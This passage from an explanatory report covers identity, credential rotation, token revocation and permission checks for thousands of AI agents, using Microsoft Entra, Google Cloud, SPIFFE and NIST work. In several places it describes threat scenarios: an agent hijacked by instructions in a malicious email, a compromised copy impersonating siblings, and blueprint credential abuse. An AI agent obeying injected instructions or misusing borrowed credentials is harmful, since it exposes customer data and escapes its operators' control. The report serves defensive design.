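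| One identity per session | A single run of refund-agent-0417 | Whatever that session may do, until it ends | 100,000 identities and 600,000 grants a day |

Using a person's account for an agent takes the least work at the start. NIST observes that many developers like to run agents on their own computers under their own logins, which makes it hard to keep a central list of agents. The company also can't cancel the agent's access without locking the clerk out, and when she leaves and IT closes her account, her agent stops too. Because the log records only her name, she can blame the agent for a refund she sent herself.

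A shared service account is less objectionable when the agents that share it are identical. Unlike the five programs in the earlier example, 25 copies of the refund agent all need the same six grants, so sharing an account gives none of them extra access. But if one copy misbehaves, the log identifies it only as "refund-agent", and cancelling the account also stops the 24 copies that were working properly.

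If each copy of an agent has its own identity, an administrator can find refund-agent-0417 in the log and disable it without disabling the others. But separate identities don't by themselves reduce what an attacker can reach. If every copy can read every customer record, one compromised copy exposes the whole customer database, just as a shared account would. The exposure shrinks only if the company also divides the work among the copies, for example by letting each one read only the records of customers in one region.

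An identity for each session can have much narrower permissions, because the company knows which customer has written in by the time the session starts and can limit access to her record. Software would have to derive the grants from rules, but the session doesn't need a permanent entry in the company's directory. Its token can carry the identifier of refund-agent-0417 and a session number, and both go out of use when the token expires. The same method would work for the 300,000 sub-agents that start each day, without leaving anything for an administrator to delete.

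The company can therefore combine the last two arrangements by issuing 5,000 lasting identities and a short-lived token for each session. Microsoft and Google both sell systems that issue lasting identities. The two systems differ mainly in where the credential is kept.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Every agent identity in Microsoft's system comes from a blueprint, which defines one kind of agent. The blueprint records the agent's name, its publisher, the roles it offers and some of its permissions. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that separate teams deploy for North America, South America, large customers and startups. Each team's deployment receives its own identity. An administrator can disable one identity, or disable all the sales assistants at once through the blueprint.

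An agent identity has an identifier and a display name but no password, key or certificate. The blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to obtain tokens for the agents made from it. If the illustrative company creates a blueprint for each definition, it has to protect credentials for 200 blueprints instead of 5,000 agents. But anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can act as any of its 25 agents.

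Suppose refund-agent-0417 needs to read a customer's record with no user involved. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* and its engineering notes from a research platform, *Google Cloud Federation* (2026), describe the exchange between the agent's software and Entra.

1. The software obtains proof of its own identity from the cloud platform on which it runs. On Azure this proof normally comes from a managed identity, an identity that Azure attaches to a running program and whose secrets Azure stores and replaces by itself.
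2. The software sends the proof to Entra in the name of the blueprint. It adds the identifier of refund-agent-0417 in a field called "fmi_path", which specifies the agent that the blueprint is acting for. Entra returns an exchange token, which Microsoft calls T1.
3. The software sends T1 back to Entra, this time in the name of refund-agent-0417, and asks for access to the customer database. Entra returns an access token with that agent as its subject.
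4. The agent presents the access token to the database, which checks it and looks up the agent's grants.

The first step means developers no longer need to leave keys in their code, as they did in older programs, because the platform can confirm the program's identity. Microsoft also lets a blueprint authenticate with a certificate or a client secret (in effect a stored password), but warns against using client secrets in production.

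When the agent acts for a person, the exchange also requires a token for that person. For example, when a support clerk signs in to the help-desk application, the application obtains a token that represents her and is addressed to the blueprint. According to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), which tracks an August change in Microsoft's documentation, the blueprint then sends Entra the clerk's token together with T1. Entra checks that the clerk's token is meant for this blueprint, that T1 belongs to the same blueprint, and that T1 identifies the agent making the request. It returns a token with the clerk as its subject and the agent as its "actor", so the database can identify both.

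Unlike the user of the OAuth printing service, the clerk can't approve new permissions along the way. An administrator has to approve them on the blueprint beforehand, and the agents made from it inherit them. This spares the clerk the stream of requests that people end up approving by reflex. All 25 copies therefore receive the same delegated permissions, whichever clerk they work for.

A blueprint can accept at most 20 external identities as proof, according to Microsoft's engineering notes, and this limit can weaken the separation between copies. If the company ran the refund agent on Google's cloud and gave each of its 25 copies a separate Google service account, it would exceed the limit. The notes recommend using one Google account for all the copies and telling them apart in Entra. Every copy then presents the same proof, and only the identifier in the "fmi_path" field distinguishes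 copy 0417 from copy 0418. A compromised copy that could reach the shared account could request a token in another copy's name. To keep the agent from handling the exchange itself, the company could use Microsoft's "sidecar", a separate program that runs beside the agent and obtains tokens for it.

Whoever creates a blueprint must name an owner, who can manage the settings, and a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The security team can contact the sponsor after an incident. Microsoft has added workflows that notify a sponsor's manager and transfer the role automatically when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, which is the signal the conference speakers in October wanted. If 100 managers sponsored the company's 5,000 agents, each would be accountable for 50. When one of them left, a colleague would inherit 50 agents she might never have seen. The security team would have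 someone to contact, but she would still have to find out what the agents did.

Some systems accept only user accounts. For these, an administrator can pair the agent identity with a user account, which gives the agent a login much like those of BNY's digital employees. Each paired account belongs to exactly one agent identity, so a company that paired all 5,000 of its agent identities would have 10,000 entries to manage. Microsoft's audit logs list the agent identity among the applications and the paired account among the users, so an investigator has to look up the identifier to learn that the "user" is an agent.

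### Google Cloud Agent Identity

Google introduced its agent identities in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* (2026). The identities follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running programs, which engineers call workloads.

Under SPIFFE, a workload does not need a stored secret to obtain its first credential, because a separate service examines the workload and issues it an identity document. In SPIRE, a widely known implementation, a central server first checks the machine, for instance by requesting a statement signed by the cloud provider. It then matches the program against registered characteristics, such as the operating-system account it runs under. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with related work at the standards body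 IETF, as the most mature way to authenticate agents, partly because it can distinguish thousands of running instances without anyone enrolling each one. They add that SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the content", so it can't rule out that an injected instruction prompted a request.

Google Cloud examines each agent and issues its identity itself. When a developer deploys an agent with this feature switched on, Google assigns it a SPIFFE identifier, which resembles a web address. The first part names the organization, and the rest gives the path to the resource that hosts the agent. An administrator can attach grants directly to this identifier. Google also issues the agent a certificate valid for 24 hours and replaces it automatically. For 5,000 agents, that means more than 1.8 million certificates a year, which is no burden if people don't have to handle them.

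To read a file in Google's cloud, the agent requests an access token, which Google binds to the agent's certificate. The receiving service accepts the token only from a sender that proves it holds the certificate's private key. Someone who copies the token to another computer lacks that key, so the service refuses the request with a 401 error. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how developers can turn off the binding, for example to let several agents share a token, but strongly discourages doing so.

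Binding addresses the kind of theft that Drift's customers suffered. It wouldn't have protected them automatically, because the stolen tokens gave access to records at Salesforce, and Google can enforce binding only where its own systems check it. For outside services, Google provides a vault that stores passwords, keys and OAuth tokens and releases them to an agent that has proved its identity. In some configurations, a gateway adds the user's credential to the outgoing request, so the agent never sees the credential. An attacker who controls the agent while it runs can still make requests through the vault or the gateway, because the agent is allowed to.

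The two designs differ in how far a theft could spread. Each Google agent has its own certificate and cannot be impersonated by other software, whereas Microsoft's system works by letting the blueprint impersonate its agents. A theft from one Google agent should therefore affect only that agent. Microsoft's design gives administrators a built-in way to manage all agents of one kind together. Google's closest equivalent is a grant to all agents in a project or the whole organization, which Google recommends for harmless permissions such as writing to the log.

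### Limits that appear with thousands of agents

Microsoft caps each blueprint at 250 agent identities when another supplier's platform creates them with app-only permissions, that is, on its own authority and not for a signed-in administrator. The illustrative company would then need at least 20 blueprints for its 5,000 agents. The cap does not apply to requests made for a signed-in person, or to Microsoft's own agent platforms, Foundry and Copilot Studio.

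The cap would hardly matter for this company. With one blueprint for each definition, it would have 200 blueprints, each holding 25 identities, a tenth of what Microsoft allows per blueprint. Using the minimum of 20 blueprints would put ten unrelated definitions under each, so an administrator could not disable all the refund agents without also disabling nine other kinds. The cap would become a serious obstacle if the company created a directory identity for every session, because 100,000 sessions would fill 400 blueprints in a day.

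Developers would reach another limit sooner. A user without administrator rights can own only 250 objects in Entra, counting all types. A developer who owned a blueprint and 25 identities for each kind of agent would reach that limit while setting up the tenth kind. The company would have to spread ownership among many developers or have administrators create the identities.

Microsoft also warns that creating related objects in quick succession can fail because Entra may not yet be able to find the first object when the request for the second arrives. It recommends retrying after progressively longer pauses. This is a nuisance at 40 new agents a working day, but if each of 100,000 daily sessions got its own identity, software would have to create more than one every second and would be retrying all the time.

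Deleting an agent's identity leaves related items behind in both systems. Microsoft's release notes announce an automated clean-up after an agent identity is deleted, but its FAQ tells administrators to remove the paired user accounts themselves. Those accounts can no longer sign in, but they don't appear as disabled, so a reviewer could mistake them for active accounts.

Deleting an agent on Google's cloud does not remove its grants, which stay in the access policies as inactive entries until someone removes them. If all of the company's agents ran there and each held its six grants individually, the 10,000 agents the company retires each year would leave 60,000 inactive entries. After six months without a clean-up, there would be 30,000 inactive entries, as many as live ones.

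A replacement agent does not inherit the old agent's grants, even if it has the same name, code and configuration. Google derives the identifier from the resource that hosts the agent, and a new deployment creates a new resource. If a developer deleted the 25 copies of the refund agent and deployed them again, an administrator would have to enter 150 grants before they could work. This is inconvenient but safer than basing identifiers on names, which would let anyone able to deploy something called "refund-agent" inherit its access. Developers can avoid most of this work by updating an existing agent instead of deleting it, because Google lets them add new code to a resource that already has an identity.

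Companies that run SPIRE themselves on Google's virtual machines face a similar trade-off. SPIRE lets each machine prove its identity in this way only once, so that other code on the machine can't repeat the process later and pose as the legitimate software. If the SPIRE program on the machine restarts and has to prove the machine's identity again, an administrator must first delete the old entry or start a new machine.

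These limits don't prevent a company from issuing 5,000 identities, but they cause problems for one that creates agents by script and relies on people to clean up afterward. Many service accounts have outlasted their purpose because they were managed this way.

### What NIST and the IETF are working on

Both systems use open standards, but an identity from one is not automatically valid in the other. NIST began work on the subject in February 2026 with the concept paper in which Booth and colleagues asked how to apply least privilege to agents. They also asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. Other questions were how to issue, update and revoke keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action.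 They named OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE among the standards that NIST might use.

The choice between fixed and temporary identity information matters most when an agent changes. At Google, an agent keeps its identifier and its grants when a developer updates its code, so an agent that used to summarize complaints can start issuing refunds under the same identifier. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts about the agent, such as a signature of its current code and model, which other systems would check at every critical operation. A changed agent would no longer match its old identity, and somebody would have to approve the new version. The check would catch an unauthorized change of model but not a prompt injection, which alters the agent's behaviour without changing its code or model.

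The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk Galluzzo gave for NIST on November 10. The responses have shaped a planned project to demonstrate how organizations can identify, authenticate and authorize agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has also published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term it now uses for AI), invites feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting another deadline. Companies looking for official instructions currently have principles and a list of candidate standards, but not yet the tested example that NIST intends to build.

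The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards, is working on the technical details. Its WIMSE group deals with the identity of workloads that communicate across several systems. Otsuka and colleagues describe AIMS, a draft that an individual contributor submitted to the group. It combines existing standards into an overall design for agents, covers how an agent's identity begins and ends, and proposes credentials that carry two identities. Its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April. They concluded that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to removal.

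At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on whether an agent's identity should refer to its software or to one running instance of it, a question the illustrative company also faces. OAuth gives each piece of client software an identifier, but *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the standard's developers have not always distinguished clearly between the two. The difference seldom matters for a printing service that behaves identically on every server. But one copy of an agent may have read a malicious email that the other 24 never saw, and a security team would want to stop only that copy.

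It is harder to decide whether sub-agents need their own identities. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to search old correspondence. The mail archive could check which sub-agent is calling, which agent started it, which clerk the work is for, or only whether the caller has permission to search. Flanagan argues that not all of these checks concern identity and that not every system needs all of them. Knowing which software is calling reveals little about whether to allow the call, and a system can verify a caller's authority without learning who granted it. This is a good reason not to give 300,000 sub-agents a day their own directory entries. The archive needs a valid token with narrow permissions, and the company can keep its own record of which agent started the sub-agent and for which clerk.

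### The case for decentralized identifiers

Microsoft, Google and SPIFFE all rely on a central service to issue identities, but a decentralized identifier (DID) doesn't need one. Its holder generates a pair of cryptographic keys, derives an identifier from them and publishes the public key where anyone can look it up, often on a blockchain. Others can then verify the holder's signatures without consulting an identity provider.

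In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give three arguments for using DIDs for agents. First, software can now create agents on demand and move them between platforms, but a conventional identity works only on the platform that issued it. Second, a central authentication service becomes a bottleneck when very many agents contact each other at once. Third, conventional credentials describe an agent as it was at enrollment and contain no information about its current state.

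In the design by Xu and colleagues, a controller registers the agent's DID on a blockchain, and an issuer signs credentials that state what the agent is able or permitted to do. Before two agents work together, one sends the other a fresh challenge. The second agent must sign its reply, present its credentials and supply evidence of its current state, such as its workload or working context. In tests on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees stayed below one dollar.

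These arguments are weak inside a single organization. The illustrative company owns the customer database, pays for the agents and decides which of them may issue refunds, so it is already the central authority. It is also unlikely to overload an authentication service, since even issuing a new token for every action would average only 12 tokens a second. Waiting seconds before each interaction would be slower than asking a central server. If each registration cost close to a dollar, identities for the 10,000 agents the company creates each year would cost up to $10,000, but a new identity for every session could cost up to $100,000 a day.

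DIDs don't eliminate the need for a trusted authority either. Anyone can generate keys and claim they belong to a refund agent, so the database would still need a credential signed by an issuer it trusts. Inside a company, that issuer would be the company itself. Xu and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the controller and the issuer act correctly, which is similar to the trust a company places in Entra. Their proposal to check an agent's current state is more useful to such a company, which could add the check to a central system without adopting a blockchain.

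The case for DIDs is stronger when agents belong to different organizations. If the refund agent has to ask a delivery company's agent about a lost parcel, it can't use its Microsoft identity, which can obtain tokens only in the organization that created it. Companies that work together regularly can solve this without DIDs by using SPIFFE. Each company can run its own identity server, and the two servers exchange the public keys they need to verify each other's certificates, by default every five minutes. The companies have to set up this connection in advance, so it doesn't help when an agent first contacts one from a company with no existing connection.

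*Re* (astral100, 2026), a response to NIST's concept paper, recommends that NIST add decentralized identifiers (DIDs) for open networks. It calls NIST's focus on enterprise standards "well-founded" and presents DIDs as a complement to them. NIST had left agents from untrusted outside sources out of its first project, so the two positions hardly conflict.

An identifier that works everywhere also creates a privacy risk for the people behind the agents. Flanagan worries that information meant to establish trust in an agent could let separate services connect one person's activities. A company may not mind if its suppliers recognize refund-agent-0417, but a customer would have more reason to object if her personal agent showed the same permanent identifier to her pharmacy, her bank and a recruiter.

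## How are credentials replaced and cancelled across thousands of agents?

Refund-agent-0417 may keep one identity for as long as it runs, but its credentials have to change because some leak and former employees keep copies of others. Microsoft and Google can automatically renew many of the credentials they issue. Keys for other services, such as a delivery company's tracking service, often stay the same until a person replaces them.

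### Replacing one key

Google Cloud recommends rotating service account keys at least every 90 days and keeping the old key working until the new one has taken over. Ilac, a software manager at Amazon Web Services, gives almost the same steps for that platform.

1. An administrator creates a second key for the same account, so that both keys work for a while.
2. She installs the new key in every program that uses the old one.
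3. She confirms that the programs work with the new key and that nothing still uses the old one. Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* includes a command that shows when a program last used an AWS key.
4. She disables the old key, watches for failures and then deletes it. Disabling comes first because she can reverse it.

This assumes that she knows everywhere the key is stored. Suppose the tracking key is in the settings of all 25 refund agents, and also in a script that an analyst wrote two years ago for a quarterly report. If the inventory omits the key, nobody begins the rotation. If it lists the key but not the script, she installs the new key in the 25 agents and misses the script. Her check then finds nothing wrong, because the script isn't due to run for another seven weeks. She disables the old key, sees no failures for several days and deletes it.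 When the report fails, the analyst may have left, and somebody has to work out what the script was for.

If the script runs during her check, she learns that something unknown still uses the old key. She can cancel the key and break whatever uses it, or leave the key active, which is easier to defend that day. A wrong credential can quickly do a lot of damage. In January 2023, several services at Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, failed because an update overwrote service tokens with the wrong values. According to Cloudflare, engineers restored one account at 18:56, but another update overwrote it again at 19:00, and the affected services went down for seven more minutes.

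### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare made the opposite mistake after attackers broke into the identity vendor Okta in October 2023 and obtained Cloudflare credentials. The company set out to rotate all of them but, out of thousands, missed one service token and three service accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's own account, that staff mistakenly believed these four were unused.

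The service token gave remote access to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. One service account had administrator rights over the bug reports, another could reach source code, and the third belonged to an isolated AWS environment. On November 14, 27 days after the break-in at Okta, attackers began trying the credentials. They opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, viewed 120 code repositories and packaged 76 of them for download. They also created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could return if Cloudflare cancelled the service account.

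On November 23 the attackers added the service account to an administrators' group, which set off an automated alert within two minutes. The security team disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert and found the fake employee 48 minutes after that. But cancelling a credential doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it. The attackers had also installed remote-control software on the server, and their last recorded activity came at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after Cloudflare had disabled the stolen account.

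Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of the leaked credentials. A better rule for doubtful cases would probably have helped more than a higher success rate. Cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, so believing that a credential is unused is a reason to cancel it. If Cloudflare had followed that rule, a connected tool would have stopped working and someone would have issued it a new credential.

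After the intrusion, Cloudflare rotated all of its more than 5,000 production credentials as part of an emergency project that occupied much of its technical staff until January 5.

### 30,000 keys on a 90-day cycle

If the illustrative company gave each agent a separate static key for each of its six grants, it would have 30,000 keys. Replacing them every 90 days would mean replacing about 333 a day, including weekends. At five minutes each, this would take three or four people every day. Secret managers such as HashiCorp Vault can rotate keys automatically, but someone still has to tell the software where each key belongs.

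If 99.9% of the replacements succeed, 30 keys remain stale after each cycle. The next cycle will catch nearly all of the keys that were missed by accident, such as when a server was restarting, but it will miss the same keys again if nobody knows where they are. Those keys will eventually be three years old, like the ones Datadog counted.

The same success rate looks worse after a theft. If thieves copy 1,000 of the company's keys and the company tries to replace them all, an average of one stolen key will still work, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The thieves can test all 1,000 with a script, so they will find any that still work.

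Routine rotation also leaves a thief plenty of time, because a key stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle works for another 45 days on average. Google Cloud argues for rotation on the grounds that a criminal may need days or weeks to discover a leaked key, which may have expired by then. That is reasonable for a key buried in old code, but malware such as Shai-Hulud collects keys as soon as it reaches a machine.

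### Leaked keys that still work

Many owners of leaked credentials don't replace them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new credentials in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, also tests whether they still work. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later.

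These percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test, and the company acknowledges that a working key may not give access to anything important. Public code also includes a lot of work by individuals who have no security team. Still, the slow decline probably means that most owners either don't know about the leak or are afraid to cancel the key. GitGuardian favors the second explanation, saying that teams avoid rotating keys because they fear outages.

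Some suppliers now make cancellation easier. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* introduces automated revocation and tokens that scanners can recognize. GitHub's emergency controls used to cancel all of a user's credentials at once, even when only one kind had leaked. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how an administrator can now cancel a single kind, such as all personal access tokens, and leave the others in place.

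### Credentials that renew themselves

Short-lived credentials remove the need for a rotation schedule. A program on Amazon's cloud can use a role, which supplies temporary credentials that expire and renew automatically. Google replaces its agents' certificates every 24 hours. If an analyst copies one of these credentials into a script, the copy soon stops working, because only the running agent receives the replacement.

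The agents then depend on the service that issues the credentials. Suppose that service fails for an hour, agents renew only at the last minute, and their expiry times are evenly spread. With ten-minute tokens, all 5,000 agents would stop within ten minutes. With one-hour tokens, half would stop within 30 minutes and the rest within the hour. With 24-hour credentials, only about 200 would stop. A longer lifetime therefore lets the company run longer without the issuing service, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential.

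Microsoft ran into this trade-off when it tried shorter-lived tokens for its users, and says they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Google advises against using expiry dates to rotate ordinary service account keys, because a key that expires before anyone replaces it causes an outage. Expiry is much safer when software renews the credentials than when a person has to remember to.

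An attacker who controls the issuing service can also obtain a token for any agent, so a failure there would be much worse than the theft of one key. The company has probably still made a good trade by replacing 30,000 keys with one service, since a security team can watch one service far more closely.

### Keys for outside services

Automatic renewal works only if the receiving system accepts short-lived credentials, and many outside services accept only a static key. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files. Among the secrets that still worked, keys for Google's services made up 19% and database logins 14%. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search or read the web, each made up 11 or 12%.

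The company can keep such keys away from its agents by storing them with an intermediary that adds the right key to each request, as Google's gateway does. Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs of this kind. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during one session without exposing a reusable credential to the agent. In SUDP, a user approves one operation, described in a standard form, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only that operation. If a prompt injection changed a refund's recipient after the user approved the refund, the custodian should reject it.

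An intermediary also makes rotation easier. If all 25 refund agents reach the delivery company through it, an administrator replaces one stored key instead of 25. But the delivery company sees a single caller, so only the intermediary's log can show which agent made a request. An agent that finds another copy of the key can also bypass the intermediary. An intruder who takes over the intermediary can use every key in it, just as the thieves who entered Drift's cloud environment could use the tokens of hundreds of customers.

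### One credential for many agents

Microsoft's blueprints concentrate risk in a similar way, because a blueprint's credential obtains the tokens for every agent made from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an attacker with permission to add a credential to a blueprint can add her own and use it to act as any of those agents, without stealing the original. Rotating the original credential would leave hers in place. Microsoft bars agents from its most powerful administrative role, but an agent can still be an Exchange administrator, with authority over its organization's email system.

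The exposure can extend beyond one company. When a software supplier publishes a blueprint and its customers create agents from it, the supplier's credential works for the agents at all of those customers. If 100 customers each ran 25 agents, one credential would control 2,500 agents. According to Datadog Security Labs, a customer can't prevent this exposure by restricting its own administrators, because the supplier manages the blueprint's credentials.

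Microsoft recommends that companies never share a credential between unrelated blueprints, keep test and production environments separate, and rotate certificates at least once a year. A company with 200 blueprints would then replace about four certificates a week, compared with 333 static keys a day, which leaves enough time for a person to check each blueprint for credentials that shouldn't be there.

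### How long a token works after its agent is disabled

Suppose the security team learns that refund-agent-0417 is following instructions from a malicious email. An administrator can disable that agent, disable its blueprint or apply a policy that blocks all agents in the organization. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that these measures prevent agents from getting new tokens. An access token that the agent already holds may still work.

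The token can keep working after it is cancelled because the receiving system checks its signature and expiry time without contacting Entra. ERNW, a security firm that tested user accounts, puts this delay at up to 90 minutes in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). The refund agent would normally take about 12 actions in that time, but a hijacked agent sending one request a second could send 5,400.

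The receiving system could instead ask the issuer about each token, which is called introspection. Entra doesn't support it, because Microsoft considers the extra call on every request too much overhead. The overhead matters less for the illustrative company, whose agents together average 12 actions a second. It could run its own authorization server with introspection, but its agents would then need that server for every action, not only when their tokens expired.

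Microsoft's alternative is continuous access evaluation. Entra notifies a receiving service of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account, and the service then rejects tokens that have not yet expired. ERNW timed this on four Microsoft services. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the common interface to data in Microsoft's cloud, took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so the times are rough, but even a five-minute delay would reduce the hijacked agent's requests from 5,400 to 300.

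However, ERNW inspected tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 (4.5%) supported the mechanism. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault were not among them. The client also chooses whether to request a token of this kind, so a thief who holds a refresh token that Microsoft hasn't tied to a device can request an ordinary access token and avoid the mechanism.

Continuous evaluation can lengthen a thief's access. Microsoft lets continuously evaluated tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that it can revoke them whenever something goes wrong. If nobody notices the theft, nothing triggers a revocation, and the token lasts far longer than an ordinary one. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued such long tokens. Administrators can restore the shorter lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

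Continuous access evaluation is more limited for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests sent to Graph, requires developers to opt in, and excludes managed identities. It revokes access when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft's detection service rates the identity as high-risk. An administrator can also declare an identity compromised with a command described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). The command takes effect quickly only if the software's tokens carry the marker for continuous evaluation. Otherwise, the tokens remain valid until they expire, typically after 60 to 90 minutes.

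None of this covers the company's customer database, because Microsoft has no public interface for other systems to receive its notifications. But the database checks the agent's grants as well as its token on every request, so if an administrator deletes the grant there, the next request will fail even if the token hasn't expired. She might have to do this in six systems to stop one agent completely, and would then have to delete 150 grants to stop all 25 copies, so the company should write a script to delete them in advance of needing it. Where a system relies only on permissions written into the token, deleting them in a central directory has no effect until the agent requests a new token.

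Software can also cancel access when nobody has reported a problem. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, describes a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. If each of the 2,000 agents that staff abandon every year stopped running as soon as it was abandoned, the policy would leave about 500 of them enabled at any time, instead of a number that keeps growing. The policy would miss an abandoned agent that still runs every night, and it would disable a useful one that runs once a year.

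### Withdrawing authority that agents have passed on

When agents pass authority to other agents, cancelling one delegation can affect several agents. Suppose a company's complaints agent and billing agent both authorize a correspondence agent to search customers' emails. The correspondence agent then authorizes a translation agent to read those in other languages. Later, the company decides that the complaints agent should no longer delegate this work.

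Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for deciding who should lose access. They treat the delegations as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. Some points are roots, which everyone trusts from the start. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. If G is the graph, reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose authority are

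T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example there are none, because the billing agent's delegation still supports both the correspondence agent and the translation agent.

A simpler system might cancel the receiving agent and everything below it, which would stop the correspondence and translation agents while the billing agent still needed them. Another might cancel everything below the withdrawn delegation, but only inside the company. If the translation agent belonged to an outside supplier, it would then keep its access to customers' emails even if it had no other source of authority.

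Errors can also arise when the company withdraws both delegations to the correspondence agent at once. If the system calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it finds that neither affects anyone, because each calculation still includes the other delegation. Combining the two results would then cancel nothing, although no path to the correspondence agent remains. Liu and colleagues sampled almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals from random graphs, choosing agents with several sources of authority, and found this kind of error in about 21% of the sets. To avoid it, the system has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it calculates which agents still have authority.

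The VERA tests replayed workflows built in LangGraph, a framework for developing agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time, while the method that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. Liu and colleagues graded each method against VERA's own rule, so these scores follow almost directly from that rule. The frequency of shared agents is more informative. They appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers ran, and in 31 of 47 graphs extracted from other developers' applications. The problem seems common enough to matter, although neither sample shows how often companies withdraw such delegations.

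The calculation itself is fast. In a graph of 2,000 agents, finding those that lose authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so 5,000 agents would take a little over a second.

VERA's rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would be wrong for a payment that two managers must approve. It also doesn't work when the correspondence agent itself is compromised, because the company should then disable that agent regardless of how many others still vouch for it.

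Liu and colleagues leave open how quickly notice of a withdrawal reaches the systems that must enforce it. They suggest allowing for v(TTL + δ) further actions, where v is the rate at which an agent acts, TTL is how long its existing authorization lasts and δ is how long the notice takes to arrive. An agent that sends one request a second, with a ten-minute token and a five-minute delay, could make 900 more requests after the company withdrew its authority.

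## Can permissions be set separately for each agent?

The illustrative company's agents take a million actions a day, and its systems check each one against 30,000 grants. Computers can do this for far more agents than any company runs. Deciding what to grant is much harder, because the right access for an agent depends on its task, the person it works for and what it has already done.

### Checking a million actions a day

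Google built one system, Zanzibar, to check permissions for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and many of its other services. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system held more than two trillion permissions and answered millions of checks a second, more than 95% of them within ten milliseconds. It had been available more than 99.999% of the time for three years. The illustrative company needs about 35 checks a second if all its work falls within office hours. Zanzibar held about 67 million times as many permissions as the company has grants.

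Zanzibar stores each permission as a statement of the form "user U has relation R to object O", such as "invoice-agent-0093 is a viewer of the payables folder". The user can also be a group, such as everyone in the payables team, and groups can contain other groups. Google's services add general rules, for example that anyone who can edit a file can also view it, or that a file has the same viewers as its folder, so Google doesn't have to store a separate statement for every person and every file.

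Google also had to keep copies of the permissions consistent in data centers around the world. Suppose an administrator removes an agent from a folder, and a colleague then adds a confidential file to it. A server with an old copy of the permissions could still show the agent the file. Pang and colleagues prevent this with timestamps. When the colleague saves the file, Zanzibar issues a timestamp, which the file service stores with the file. Later checks on that file must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Most checks can still use a nearby copy, which keeps them fast.

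A company can do this without Google's data centers. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) tested OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar's design, on a laptop. With 786,000 stored relations, including delegations to agents, the median check took just under seven milliseconds. At that speed, a laptop handling the company's 35 checks per second one at a time would be busy about a quarter of the time, although some checks took much longer than the median.

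### Roles, attributes and relationships

The company's invoice agent, for example, reads the bills that suppliers email, compares them with purchase orders and schedules payments. Its six grants let it read the invoice inbox, read purchase orders, read supplier records, add notes to an invoice, schedule payments up to a limit and email suppliers. An administrator could enter all six grants for each of the agent's 25 copies, but she would more likely write rules that cover all the copies. Security engineers usually write such rules in terms of roles, attributes or relationships.

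A role is a named set of permissions. The administrator creates the role "invoice processor" with the six permissions and assigns it to all 25 copies. If she later changes the role, every copy's access changes too. Roles multiply when similar agents need slightly different access. If each copy should be limited to one of ten regions and one of three payment limits, she needs 30 roles to cover every combination.

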